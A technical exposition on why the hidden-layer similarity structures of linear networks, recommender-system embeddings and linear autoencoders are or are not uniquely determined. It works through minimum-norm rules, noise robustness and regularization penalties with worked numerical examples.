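Braun and colleagues' proof matches the singular vectors of the two layers one by one, which is strictly valid only if the singular values are all different. If two singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not unique, because any rotation of the pair serves equally well. The conclusion still holds, because the square root of a table of inner products is the same whichever singular vectors we use to compute it.

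We can now finish the example with two inputs and two outputs, where

X = [[1, 0], [0, 2]], W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], Ŷ = WX = [[2, 2], [1, 4]]

W is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, 3 and 1, so (WᵀW)^½ = W. The minimum weight-norm rule then gives XᵀWX = [[2, 2], [2, 8]], so the cosine similarity is 2/√(2 × 8) = 0.5.

The minimum representation-norm rule uses the square root of ŶᵀŶ = [[5, 8], [8, 20]], which is [[11, 8], [8, 26]]/√37. The cosine similarity is therefore 8/√(11 × 26), or about 0.47.

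The table compares these solutions with two from the previous section.

| Solution | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer copies the input | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| First layer computes the output | 12 | 27 | 0.8 |
| Minimum weight-norm | 8 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Minimum representation-norm | 8.96 | 12.17 | 0.47 |

The difference between 0.5 and 0.47 comes from the units of the inputs. Suppose we measure the second input number in units twice as large, so that the training inputs become (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the targets stay the same. The least-squares map is now Ŷ, so the minimum weight-norm similarity matrix becomes (ŶᵀŶ)^½, which is the minimum representation-norm matrix. The cosine in the minimum weight-norm matrix has therefore changed from 0.5 to 0.47, although the task is the same. The minimum representation-norm matrix does not change under any invertible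 linear recoding of the inputs, because recoding does not change the fitted outputs.

After the change of units, the inputs are whitened, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If XXᵀ = I, then ‖H‖² = ‖W₁X‖² = ‖W₁‖², so the two rules minimise the same quantity and have the same solutions. Braun and colleagues state this result for inputs whitened so that the average Σxx = XXᵀ/P is the identity. Under that convention, ‖H‖² is P times ‖W₁‖², and the minimum weight-norm similarity matrix is √P times the minimum activity-norm one, but the angles between hidden representations are the same.

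The angles also agree, whatever the inputs, when the network has a single output number, because both matrices are then multiples of ŶᵀŶ. In the adding task, the hidden activities for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all point the same way under either rule, and the activity for (1, 1) is twice as long as the others.

### The hierarchy of items again

Braun and colleagues apply both rules to the task in which a network learns the places of 16 items in a binary tree. The first layer can no longer contain the elephant, which has no part in the solutions with the smallest weights or the smallest activity. The grid of hidden activities instead looks like random noise, because R is arbitrary and mixes the units. R cancels out of the similarity matrix, which has clear structure.

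Under the minimum representation-norm rule, it mirrors the hierarchy, and two items are more similar the closer they are in the tree. The values follow from the targets. The input vectors are linearly independent, so the network can fit the targets exactly and Ŷ = Y. The inner product of two targets is the number of nodes the two items share. Taking the square root of that table gives these cosine similarities:

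| Pair of items | Shared nodes | Cosine between targets | Cosine between hidden activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair at the bottom of the tree | 4 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| Same group of four | 3 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Same group of eight | 2 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Only the root in common | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The hidden layer preserves the order of the similarities but spreads the items further apart than the targets do. The random input vectors do not affect these numbers.

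Under the minimum weight-norm rule, the similarity matrix reflects both the hierarchy and the input statistics. Random input vectors with this many entries often have cosines of about ±0.25 by chance, and these carry over into the hidden layer. Two items from distant branches can therefore look related because their input vectors happen to overlap. If the inputs had been perpendicular and of unit length, the matrix would have reflected only the hierarchy.

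### The earlier result for whitened inputs

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had already proved, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, that networks with the smallest weights share one similarity matrix. They wanted to explain why the similarities among neural responses to a set of objects are much the same across people, and even between people and monkeys, although individual neurons differ greatly from one brain to the next. In their model, two networks with the smallest weights differ by a rotation, which changes the behaviour of every unit but none of the similarities.

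Their proof needed stronger assumptions, which Braun and colleagues list:

- The inputs are whitened.
- The network has as many inputs as outputs.
- The matrix Σyx, which relates inputs to targets, has full rank.

Together these assumptions exclude irrelevant and unobserved directions, so the only remaining freedom is the choice of the invertible matrix Q. Braun and colleagues drop all three assumptions. This matters in practice because a network that sorts large images into a few classes has far more inputs than outputs. It also matters for the theory because whitening hides the difference between small weights and small activity.

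Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived a second relation, between hidden activity and behaviour. If the weights are the smallest possible, the table of inner products between outputs is the square of the table for hidden activities. Every distinction among the items is sharper in behaviour than in the hidden layer, in proportion to its strength. In the outputs for the tree of 16 items, the division into two halves is 15 times as strong as the division between two neighbouring items. In the hidden layer, it is only √15, or about 3.9, times as strong. Saxe and colleagues mention some evidence that categories are more separated in behaviour, but note that nobody had tested the exact relation in detail.

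For minimum weight-norm solutions, this relation also depends on whitened inputs. In the example with two inputs, squaring the minimum weight-norm matrix [[2, 2], [2, 8]] gives [[8, 20], [20, 68]], but the outputs' Gram matrix is [[5, 8], [8, 20]]. For minimum representation-norm solutions, the relation holds for any inputs, because their similarity matrix is by definition the square root of the outputs' Gram matrix.

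Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli speculate that the agreement between species may be a sign that each brain has found a nearly optimal solution to similar tasks. They are right to be cautious, because identical similarity matrices don't show that networks have the smallest weights. Networks with the smallest weights do have identical similarity matrices, but so do two networks that both copy their inputs into the hidden layer.

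### Data-determined and task-reflecting similarities

Braun and colleagues call both minimum-norm solutions task-specific. But the same two training examples give a cosine similarity of 0.5 under one rule for choosing a solution and 0.47 under the other, so the data determine the similarities only once a rule is chosen.

The rule must also specify the architecture. *Representation Costs in Data Science* shows that adding layers to a linear network changes what weight decay penalises. With L layers, the penalty depends on the singular values of the overall map raised to the power 2/L, so weight decay favours maps with few large singular values more strongly in deeper networks. The penalty is different again for convolutional and diagonal networks, whose weight matrices have a restricted form. Depth also changes the similarities. When a network with three layers of weights has the smallest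 possible weights, each layer's singular values are the cube roots of the overall map's. For the two-input example, the cosine is about 0.35 in the first hidden layer and 0.62 in the second, compared with 0.5 in the single hidden layer of the two-layer network.

A similarity matrix can be unique and still be unrelated to the task. For example, the rule of copying the input into the hidden layer and leaving the rest of the computation to the readout selects a single solution for the training data, with the similarity matrix XᵀX. Because the inputs are part of the training data, the data completely determine this matrix, and the representation is task-specific by the formal definition. But the matrix would be the same for any targets. Lazy learning in a very wide layer comes close to this.

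It is therefore useful to separate two properties. A similarity matrix is data-determined if the data and the selection rule leave only one possibility. It is task-reflecting if it depends on the targets, so that a different task on the same inputs would change it. Four rules differ as follows:

| Selection rule | Similarity matrix | Changes with the targets? | Changes when the inputs are recoded? |
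|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | XᵀX | No | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | Xᵀ(WᵀW)^½X | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum representation-norm | (ŶᵀŶ)^½ | Yes | No |
| Compute the output in the first layer | ŶᵀŶ | Yes | No |

If we keep the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) from the two-input example but change the task to reproducing them, the cosine falls to zero under both minimum-norm rules. The values of 0.5 and 0.47 therefore came from the targets of the original task, which mixed the two inputs.

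Any rule that picks a single solution gives a unique similarity matrix. A rule that required the matrix for the 16 items to look like a drawing of an elephant could do this, but almost all the structure would come from the rule. The minimum-norm rules deserve more attention because they are simple, favour no particular picture, and may describe what noise or training does to real networks.

An observer who knows that a network is a minimum representation-norm solution can square its similarity matrix to get the inner products of all its outputs. By the theorem on equal similarity matrices, these determine the outputs up to a rotation or reflection. The observer still can't tell which output number means "plant" and which means "animal", but can tell how the network groups the items. The observer can do the same for a minimum weight-norm solution if they also know the inputs.

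An observer who assumes the wrong rule can be confidently wrong about the network's outputs. The copying network in the two-input example has the similarity matrix [[1, 0], [0, 4]]. An observer who took it for a minimum representation-norm solution would square this matrix, get [[1, 0], [0, 16]], and conclude that the two outputs are perpendicular. The actual outputs are (2, 1) and (2, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

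## Noise in the inputs, noise in the weights, and new data

Each minimum-norm rule singles out one similarity matrix, but that doesn't explain why a network would satisfy the rule. Braun and colleagues therefore ask whether task-specific representations have a practical advantage. For networks that already fit their training data, they consider tolerance to input noise, tolerance to weight noise, and performance on a second data set. Only tolerance to weight noise favours task-specific representations.

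Input noise and new data cannot fix the similarities between a network's hidden representations, because both demands concern only the network's outputs. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the similarity matrix but leaves every output the same. This argument needs almost no calculation, but the calculations are still useful because they show which functions best meet each demand.

### Noise in the inputs

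Add to each training input x a vector ξ of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σₓ². The error in the output becomes

(W₂W₁x − y) + W₂W₁ξ

Squaring this gives the original squared error, a cross term that averages to zero, and the squared length of W₂W₁ξ, which averages to σₓ²‖W₂W₁‖². Braun and colleagues define the loss as half the mean squared error, so

expected loss = training loss + ½σₓ²‖W₂W₁‖²

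All general linear solutions have the same training loss, so the least-squares solutions tolerate input noise best because they have the smallest overall map. In the adding task whose third input is always zero in training, input noise therefore favours networks that ignore that input. The noise does not affect how the hidden layer arranges the training inputs.

In a nonlinear network, input noise also affects the output only through the function the network computes. The rich and lazy networks that Flesch and colleagues compared differed in their tolerance of noisy inputs, so they must have computed different functions on those inputs. The difference in their hidden layers cannot explain the result by itself.

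Experiments on image classifiers give mixed results. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations of an image chosen to cause a wrong answer. On ImageNet1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, more robust networks had more similar hidden representations by all four measures. On two other image sets, only a measure based on nearest neighbours rose significantly with robustness. The networks' predictions on ordinary ImageNet1k images agreed less as robustness increased, but training new linear readouts on the hidden layers made them agree more. These results do not conflict with the theorem, which concerns the solutions that robustness permits, because adversarial training may still lead networks to similar hidden layers on some data sets.

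### New data

Suppose a network must fit its original data as well as possible and, among the solutions that do so, have the smallest error on a second data set with inputs X̃ and targets Ỹ. Let W be the least-squares map for the original data. The overall map can differ from W only in its response to unobserved directions, so it has the form W + Z̃Pᵤ. Braun and colleagues show that the best choice is

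Z̃ = (Ỹ − WX̃)(PᵤX̃)⁺ + Γ̃P̃ᵤ

The first bracket contains the errors that W makes on the new data. Multiplying by the pseudo-inverse fits these errors using only the parts of the new inputs that lie in directions the original data never covered. The last term is arbitrary because P̃ᵤ keeps only directions that neither the original data nor the new data cover.

In the three-input adding task, suppose the second data set is the single input (1, 0, 1) with target 3. The least-squares map (1, 1, 0) gives 1, which is 2 too low. Since the third input is 1, a third weight of 2 corrects the error, so the best map is (1, 1, 2). A minimum weight-norm network ignores the third input and so gets this example wrong, although its representation is task-specific, while a task-agnostic network can get it right.

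Any factorisation of the best map works equally well, so the hidden layer can still have almost any similarity structure. Braun and colleagues conclude that the hidden activities on the original inputs carry no information about performance on the second data set. This is true if the hidden layer has enough spare units. If the training activities span the hidden space, they and the fitted outputs fully determine the readout, which may then be unable to produce the outputs the new data require.

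Generalisation and similarity also come apart in trained networks. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy samples from the same source. They called two hidden layers aligned if an input's neighbours in one predict its neighbours in the other. For a linear network with one output, they derived the correlation between the input directions that two networks learn. When the signal and the noise are equally strong, it is:

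| Training examples per input dimension | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 |

In nonlinear networks and on real data, alignment was also lowest near the point where networks can just fit all their examples. Stronger alignment did not always accompany better generalisation. In the linear model, each network's hidden layer is essentially one-dimensional and points along the function the network has learned. The hidden layers differ because the networks have learned different functions from different samples, not because of the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe.

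### Noise in the weights

Now leave the inputs alone and add random matrices Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ to the two layers. Their entries are independent, with mean zero and variances σ₁² and σ₂². With h = W₁x, the output is

(W₂ + Ξ₂)(W₁ + Ξ₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂h + Ξ₂Ξ₁x

The cross terms again average to zero. If the network has m outputs and k hidden units, the average squared lengths of the three noise terms are:

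- σ₁²‖W₂‖²‖x‖² for W₂Ξ₁x. The readout passes on the noise in the first layer, so large readout weights amplify it.
- mσ₂²‖h‖² for Ξ₂h. Noise in the readout multiplies the hidden activity, so strong activity amplifies it.
- mkσ₁²σ₂²‖x‖² for Ξ₂Ξ₁x. This term does not depend on the weights.

Summing over the P training examples gives

expected loss = training loss + (1/2P)(mσ₂²‖H‖² + σ₁²‖X‖²‖W₂‖² + constant)

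Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022) had already derived the same two weight-dependent terms in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*. Braun and colleagues set σ₁² = 1/‖X‖² and σ₂² = 1/m, which reduces the terms to ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖². Minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, so they, and no others, tolerate this noise best.

Input noise has the same effect on any two networks that compute the same function, but weight noise can affect them differently. If Q doubles the hidden activity and halves the readout, the function stays the same, but noise in the readout increases the error more and noise in the first layer increases it less. The network least affected by weight noise balances these two effects.

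The table shows both costs for the task with two inputs and two outputs. The last row is for the network whose hidden activities lie almost on one line.

| Solution | ‖H‖² | ‖W₂‖² | Weight-noise cost, ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Input-noise cost, ‖W₂W₁‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer copies the input | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| First layer computes the output | 25 | 2 | 27 | 10 |
| Minimum weight-norm | 10 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
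| Minimum representation-norm | 6.08 | 6.08 | 12.17 | 10 |
| Activities almost on one line | 2 | 90,005 | 90,007 | 10 |

Braun and colleagues checked the formulas on a random task with six inputs, two outputs, 16 hidden units and four training examples. They moved networks through each family of solutions in 100 small random steps and averaged the loss over 500,000 noise samples at each step. As predicted, least-squares solutions, including the minimum weight-norm ones, had the lowest loss under input noise, and minimum representation-norm solutions had the lowest loss under weight noise. They report a broadly similar pattern in nonlinear networks that classify handwritten digits.

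### The amount of noise

With other variances, the objective is a‖H‖² + b‖W₂‖², where a = mσ₂² and b = σ₁²‖X‖². The previous section showed that changing the relative weight of the two terms only multiplies the best similarity matrix by a constant, which here is √(b/a).

The constant can still affect which of two particular networks is better. Suppose both layers in the two-output example have noise of variance 0.01. The weight-dependent part of the expected loss is then 0.100 for the minimum weight-norm solution and 0.106 for the minimum representation-norm solution, so their order is reversed. For the best solution, it is 0.096. That solution's similarity matrix is the minimum representation-norm matrix multiplied by √2.5, or about 1.58.

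A best solution exists only if both layers are noisy. If only the first layer is noisy, the penalty is b‖W₂‖², and a network can always lower it by shrinking the readout and enlarging the hidden activity. If only the readout is noisy, the network can keep shrinking its hidden activity instead.

So far we have compared only networks that fit the data as well as possible. A network that minimises the whole noisy loss has some training error but is more robust. Orvieto and colleagues show that noise of variance σ² in both layers in effect adds a penalty proportional to the nuclear norm of the network's fitted outputs. The penalty lowers every singular value of those outputs by σ²√m‖X‖, or to zero if the value is smaller than that. The similarity matrix is still unique, but its angles now depend on the amount of noise. In the two-output example, the cosine between the hidden activities is 0.47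 for very weak noise and 0.54 for a variance of 0.1. At a variance of about 0.39, the smaller singular value reaches zero and the cosine reaches 1, so the network has only one of the two directions it needs to fit the data.

Training with noise is erratic in wide networks because the constant term in the expected loss grows with the number of hidden units, although this term does not affect which solution is best. Orvieto and colleagues trained linear networks while adding noise to the weights before each gradient step. Networks with 50 hidden units came close to minimising the penalised loss, but those with 300 did so only when the noise affected one randomly chosen layer at a time, which removes the constant term.

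### Both kinds of noise together

If the inputs and the weights are both noisy, the input noise also passes through the noisy weights, which adds terms in ‖W₁‖² and ‖W₂‖². Braun and colleagues solve this case for whitened inputs. With suitable variances, the noise penalty then consists of ‖W₂W₁‖² and the sum of squared weights. Minimum weight-norm solutions minimise both terms, and for whitened inputs the minimum representation-norm rule gives the same angles.

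For other inputs, Braun and colleagues say only that the best solutions depend on the input statistics and are harder to describe. The terms do combine neatly, however. The cost of noise in the readout is proportional to the trace of W₁CW₁ᵀ, where

C = XXᵀ/P + σₓ²I

is the average product of each pair of input numbers once the input noise is included. The derivation for weight noise then works as before, with W₁C^½ in place of H and WC^½ in place of Ŷ. Up to a constant factor, the similarity matrix is

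XᵀC^−½(C^½WᵀWC^½)^½C^−½X

It is unique, so the representation remains task-specific. Very weak input noise gives the minimum representation-norm angles if the training inputs span the input space. Very strong input noise makes C almost a multiple of the identity and gives the minimum weight-norm angles. In the two-output example, the cosine rises from 0.47 without input noise to 0.49 at a noise variance of 1, and approaches 0.5 as the noise grows.

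### Weight noise as an explanation of shared representations

Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to weight noise may explain why brains and artificial networks often have similar representations. Connections between neurons vary in strength, and penalties on large weights are common in machine learning. But they call this an inductive bias, a tendency of learning to favour some solutions over others, rather than a general principle. Their theorems rank finished networks and do not describe how a network would reach the best one. Gradient noise during training is a separate mechanism, which *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) considers for deep linear networks.

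Similar representations do not show that the networks were selected for robustness, because other causes can also produce minimum-norm solutions. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a minimum-norm rule makes the similarities unique in nonlinear networks as well, regardless of why the rule holds.

The advantage may also be small. With the variances Braun and colleagues chose, the minimum representation-norm solution in the two-output example has an expected loss about 0.46 lower than the minimum weight-norm solution. If both variances are a hundred times smaller, the difference is about 0.005. Weak noise greatly increases the expected loss of the network with a readout weight of 300, but the better solutions have nearly the same expected loss.

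The result also depends on the kind of noise. The theorem assumes that the noise in a weight does not depend on the weight's size. If the noise is instead proportional to the weight, doubling a hidden unit's input weights and halving its readout weights scales their noise by the same factors, so the distribution of outputs stays the same. The copying and stretched networks for addition would then be equally robust, although their similarity matrices differ.

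## Item embeddings in recommender systems

A recommender system uses the choices of many people to predict what one person will like. Matrix factorisation, a standard method, gives each user and each item a short vector of numbers, called an embedding. It scores an item for a user by the inner product of their vectors. Engineers often reuse the item vectors to compare items, treating two items as similar if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is close to 1.

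Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that the cosine similarities between item embeddings can be arbitrary even when training has fixed every score. They found that one common training penalty determines the similarities and another does not, which is the same division that Braun and colleagues describe for linear networks.

The model is a two-layer linear network. Let X now be a table with one row per user and one column per item, with a 1 wherever the user chose the item. The model approximates this table by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. A user's row of choices is the network's input, the user vector is the hidden activity, and B is the readout. The network is an autoencoder because it is trained to reproduce its input.

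### The two penalties

Steck and colleagues compare two training objectives, in which λ sets the strength of the penalty:

- Product penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- Factor penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The factor penalty applies to the user vectors XA, not to the matrix A.

The product penalty depends on A and B only through ABᵀ, so replacing them with AD and BD⁻¹, for any invertible diagonal matrix D, changes neither the scores nor the penalty. But D can stretch some coordinates more than others, which can change the angles between embeddings.

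Suppose there are two films and six users. Four users watched both films, one watched only film A, and one watched only film B. If the penalty is very weak and the vectors have two dimensions, the model reproduces this table almost exactly. Here are three ways to do so:

| Film A, film B | User who watched only A | User who watched both | Cosine between the films | Cosine between the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
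| (1, ½), (1, −½) | (½, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1) | (½, ½) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.71 |
| (1, 2), (1, −2) | (½, ¼) | (1, 0) | −0.6 | 0.89 |

All three versions give the same scores, but the films are similar in one, unrelated in another and opposed in the third. Stretching the films' second coordinate shrinks the users' second coordinate, so the users look more alike as the films look less alike.

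The freedom is larger than a diagonal rescaling, because the product penalty permits every invertible Q, as in the linear network.

If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes all the item vectors perpendicular to one another. Each item is then similar only to itself, which Steck and colleagues call "quite a bizarre result". Apart from a rotation, this is the network whose first layer computes the output, so each user vector is the list of that user's predicted scores. Another choice of D gives the network that copies its input, so the similarities between users are those of the raw table.

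The factor penalty is smallest when the two factors share each singular value equally, as in the linear network, so it excludes these rescalings and leaves only rotations and reflections. *Regularized Singular Value Decomposition and Application to Recommender System* (Zheng, Ding and Nie, 2018) derives the solution, in which training lowers each singular value of X by λ, or to zero if it is smaller than λ, before splitting it between the factors. For the two films, a very weak factor penalty gives a cosine of 0.5.

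The factor penalty, which fixes the cosines, tends to give worse recommendations. Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which the product penalty predicted held-out choices more accurately. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models*, also find that factor-type penalties impose a rigid structure that limits a model's predictive power. An engineer who picks a penalty for its accuracy may well pick the product penalty, which leaves the cosines arbitrary.

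### How closely the penalties match the linear-network solutions

With W₁ = Aᵀ and W₂ = B, the product penalty is ‖W₂W₁‖² and the factor penalty is ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖². These are the quantities that least-squares and minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. The difference in freedom also holds at any penalty strength, and even when the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce the table. The one exception is when the last singular value the model keeps equals the next one it drops, in which case the data do not determine which direction to keep.

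The solutions match only in the limit as λ approaches zero, and only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce X. For any fixed positive λ, the recommender fits its training table less accurately because doing so makes the penalty smaller.

A recommender at that limit would be useless, because it would return only what the user had already chosen. With the product penalty at λ = 1, the user who has watched only film A gets a score of 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B, and the nonzero score for B allows the model to recommend it. Strengthening the factor penalty also changes the angle between the films. Their cosine rises from 0.5 for a very weak penalty to 0.67 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 1, when the model loses the direction that distinguishes them.

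Braun and colleagues define their similarity matrix for hidden activities, which here are the user vectors, while Steck and colleagues are mainly interested in the items, whose vectors are readout weights. The same conclusion holds for both, because any Q that changes the user vectors applies the inverse change to the item vectors. If Q can only be a rotation or reflection, both sets of similarities are unique.

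### A simulated catalogue

Steck and colleagues knew of no good measure of whether two real items are similar in meaning, so they simulated data in which they knew which items were similar. They assigned 1,000 items at random to five clusters and gave each item a popularity, with a few items in each cluster far more popular than the rest. Each of 20,000 users had random preferences among the clusters and chose items according to those preferences and the items' popularity. Some users chose many more items than others.

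They then trained 50-dimensional vectors, with λ = 10,000 for the product penalty and λ = 100 for the factor penalty. These values are less different than they look, because the product penalty halves the contribution of a direction with a singular value of 100, and the factor penalty removes every direction with a singular value below 100.

Steck and colleagues computed three tables of item cosines from the model with the product penalty, using a different rescaling for each. The tables differed greatly, even though they came from the same model with the same scores and the researchers avoided extreme choices of D. The factor penalty gave a single table, which differed from the other three.

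Steck and colleagues compared the tables with the true clusters by eye, without scoring how well each table recovered them. The simulation therefore shows how much the cosines can vary, but not that either penalty finds the right similarities. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique scaling given by the factor penalty is the best one for comparing meanings.

Nonlinear networks have the same freedom wherever a linear readout follows a hidden layer. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible matrix into a trained classifier of handwritten digits and put its inverse into the readout. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden activities changed by 0.13 on average. About eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours stayed in its top ten.

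### Unique similarities that disagree

*Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (Stark, 2015) described the same freedom in matrix factorisation without a penalty, nine years before Steck and colleagues published their result. In Stark's example, a suitable matrix stretches one coordinate and makes two almost parallel user vectors almost perpendicular.

Stark also saw that a penalty on the lengths of the vectors does not fully solve the problem. Two penalties can each make the distances between users unique and still give different distances. The two films provide a case. Suppose we replace the factor penalty with λ(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), which penalises the weights in A instead of the user vectors, and make it very weak. Like the factor penalty, it leaves only rotations and reflections, but the results differ:

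| Penalty | Cosine between the films | Distance between the user who watched only A and a user who watched both |
|---|---|---|
| ‖XA‖² + ‖B‖² | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² | 0 | 1 |

The weight penalty even reproduces the bizarre table in which each item is similar only to itself.

Stark's own remedy was to represent each user by a probability distribution and each item by the probabilities of its possible ratings. The distance between two users then determines how often an observer could correctly guess which of them gave a rating, if the observer could choose the most revealing item imaginable. Stark proved that the representation is unique in a special case with very informative ratings, but not in general.

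Steck and colleagues suggest comparing users or items in the fitted table XABᵀ instead, which no choice of Q can change. The similarities then depend only on the model's predictions, but those predictions can reproduce unwanted patterns in the data. *Do Similarity Measures Measure Similarity?* (2026) shows that part of the link between popularity and item similarity exists before any model is trained, because some users are more active than others. If a few people watch nearly everything, two films can share many viewers without having anything else in common.

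### Normalising vectors during training

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes the problem to the training objective rather than to cosine similarity. Bouhsine proposes requiring every item vector to have length 1 throughout training. A rescaling D would usually change some of these lengths, so the constraint would rule it out.

Bouhsine states this as a theorem for every diagonal D other than the identity, but overlooks that an increase in one coordinate can offset a decrease in another, leaving a vector's length unchanged. For example, if four items have the vectors (±1, ±1)/√2, multiplying the squares of their first coordinates by 1.5 and the squares of their second coordinates by 0.5 keeps all four lengths at 1 but raises the cosine between (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 from 0 to 0.5.

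Such exceptions are rare for diagonal rescalings, because in k dimensions k items are generally enough to exclude them all. But the model can also use any other invertible Q. An item vector b keeps length 1 only if bᵀQᵀQb = 1, which is one equation in the entries of QᵀQ. That matrix is symmetric, with k(k + 1)/2 independent entries, so it generally takes that many items to force it to be the identity and leave only rotations and reflections. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, used a similar count to measure the freedom in word vectors.

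With 50 dimensions, at least 1,275 items are needed for unit-length vectors to fix the cosines. The simulated catalogue had only 1,000, so requiring unit length would have left at least 275 independent ways to change them. A large commercial catalogue would normally have enough items, but the constraint would then usually change the model's scores too, because the length of an item's vector could no longer carry information such as the item's popularity. Bouhsine acknowledges that training under the constraint solves a different problem.

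Normalising both sets of vectors is a stronger condition. *Contrastive learning* methods do this when they train a network to place matching pairs, such as two versions of one image, close together on a sphere. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that such training can recover the hidden factors behind the data up to a rotation or reflection. The proof assumes the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and matching pairs follow a particular distribution around each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers whose feature and class vectors all have length 1.

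Normalising vectors to length 1 only after training does not help, because the cosine already divides by their lengths. In the film example, the cosines would still be 0.6, 0 and −0.6. Bouhsine agrees that normalisation has to be part of training.

Training on angles also produces different similarities from training on inner products. *Closing the Long-Short View Gap in Sequential Recommendation without Cached History* (2026) compares the two on data from the shopping site Taobao. In a two-dimensional map of the item vectors, popular and unpopular items were heavily mixed after training on inner products, but training on angles arranged them more clearly by popularity, from the most popular at one end of the main group to the least popular at the other.

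## What training selects in linear autoencoders and deep linear networks

Each minimum-norm rule gives one similarity matrix, but training may use no penalty, or may stop long before it reaches the penalty's minimum. Weight decay, the starting weights and the randomness of the training steps can all affect which solution a network reaches. For linear networks, researchers have worked out how each of these factors affects the similarities.

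Many of these results concern the linear autoencoder, a two-layer linear network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer narrower than the input. Because of this bottleneck, it cannot keep everything. With k hidden units, the best it can do is keep the inputs' k principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. If the columns of U are these directions, the best overall map is UUᵀ, and the weights are

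W₁ = VUᵀ and W₂ = UV⁻¹

for any invertible k-by-k matrix V. The data determine which directions survive, but V can stretch and skew them in the hidden layer. The similarity matrix is XᵀU(VᵀV)UᵀX, so all its freedom lies in VᵀV.

### Weight decay leaves only rotations and reflections

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, compared training without a penalty, with a penalty λ‖W₂W₁‖² on the overall map, and with weight decay, λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²). The three give different solutions even in a linear autoencoder with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Suppose the only training input is 2 and λ is 1. Without a penalty, any two weights whose product is 1 are optimal, and these pairs form a curve. The penalty on the overall map lowers the best product to 0.8, but the solutions still form a curve. Weight decay lowers the product to 0.75 and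 also requires the two weights to be equal, so the only solutions are both weights at about 0.87 or both at about −0.87.

In larger networks, weight decay makes the readout the transpose of the first layer. To see why, let E = (I − W₂W₁)XXᵀ. Where the derivatives of the penalised error are zero,

λW₁ = W₂ᵀE and λW₂ = EW₁ᵀ

Kunin and colleagues show that E is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues at such a point. Transposing the right-hand equation and subtracting it from the other gives

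(W₁ − W₂ᵀ)(E + λI) = 0

Since E + λI is invertible, W₁ = W₂ᵀ. This is stronger than balance, which requires only that W₁W₁ᵀ equal W₂ᵀW₂.

At the minimum, W₁ = RDUᵀ, where R is orthogonal and D is diagonal. The squared entries of D are 1 − λ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the sum of the squared input components along principal direction i. If σᵢ² is smaller than λ, the network drops that direction. R cancels from the similarity matrix, so weight decay fixes all the similarities. Every local minimum is global, so gradient descent with small enough steps reaches one of these solutions from almost any starting point.

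Kunin and colleagues started from an earlier paper, which had reported, with a theorem, that singular value decomposition of a trained linear autoencoder's readout recovers the principal directions. This should be impossible if V is arbitrary. They looked at the paper's code and found that it used weight decay, which the theorem did not mention. The theorem was later retracted.

Their experiments agreed with the theory. They trained autoencoders with nine hidden units on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The readout's singular vectors matched the principal directions only with weight decay, and not with the penalty on the overall map, which has the same effect as input noise.

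### Unequal penalties remove the rotations too

In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) gave each hidden unit a penalty of a different strength. The regularized loss is lowest when each unit encodes exactly one principal component, with only its sign undetermined. The unit with the weakest penalty encodes the component with the most variance, the unit with the next weakest penalty encodes the next component, and so on.

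The word "eventually" in the title refers to how slowly this happens. Take two directions with variances 4 and 1, and two units with penalties 0.1 and 0.2. At the best solution, the overall map multiplies the two components by 0.975 and 0.8. Rotating the hidden layer by an angle θ leaves the reconstruction error unchanged and raises the penalty by

2(0.2 − 0.1)(0.975 − 0.8) sin²θ = 0.035 sin²θ

The objective is therefore only 0.035 above its minimum even when each unit carries the wrong component, whereas dropping the weaker component would raise it by 0.64. Gradient descent soon finds the right directions, then moves slowly towards the right rotation because the objective is nearly flat along the way.

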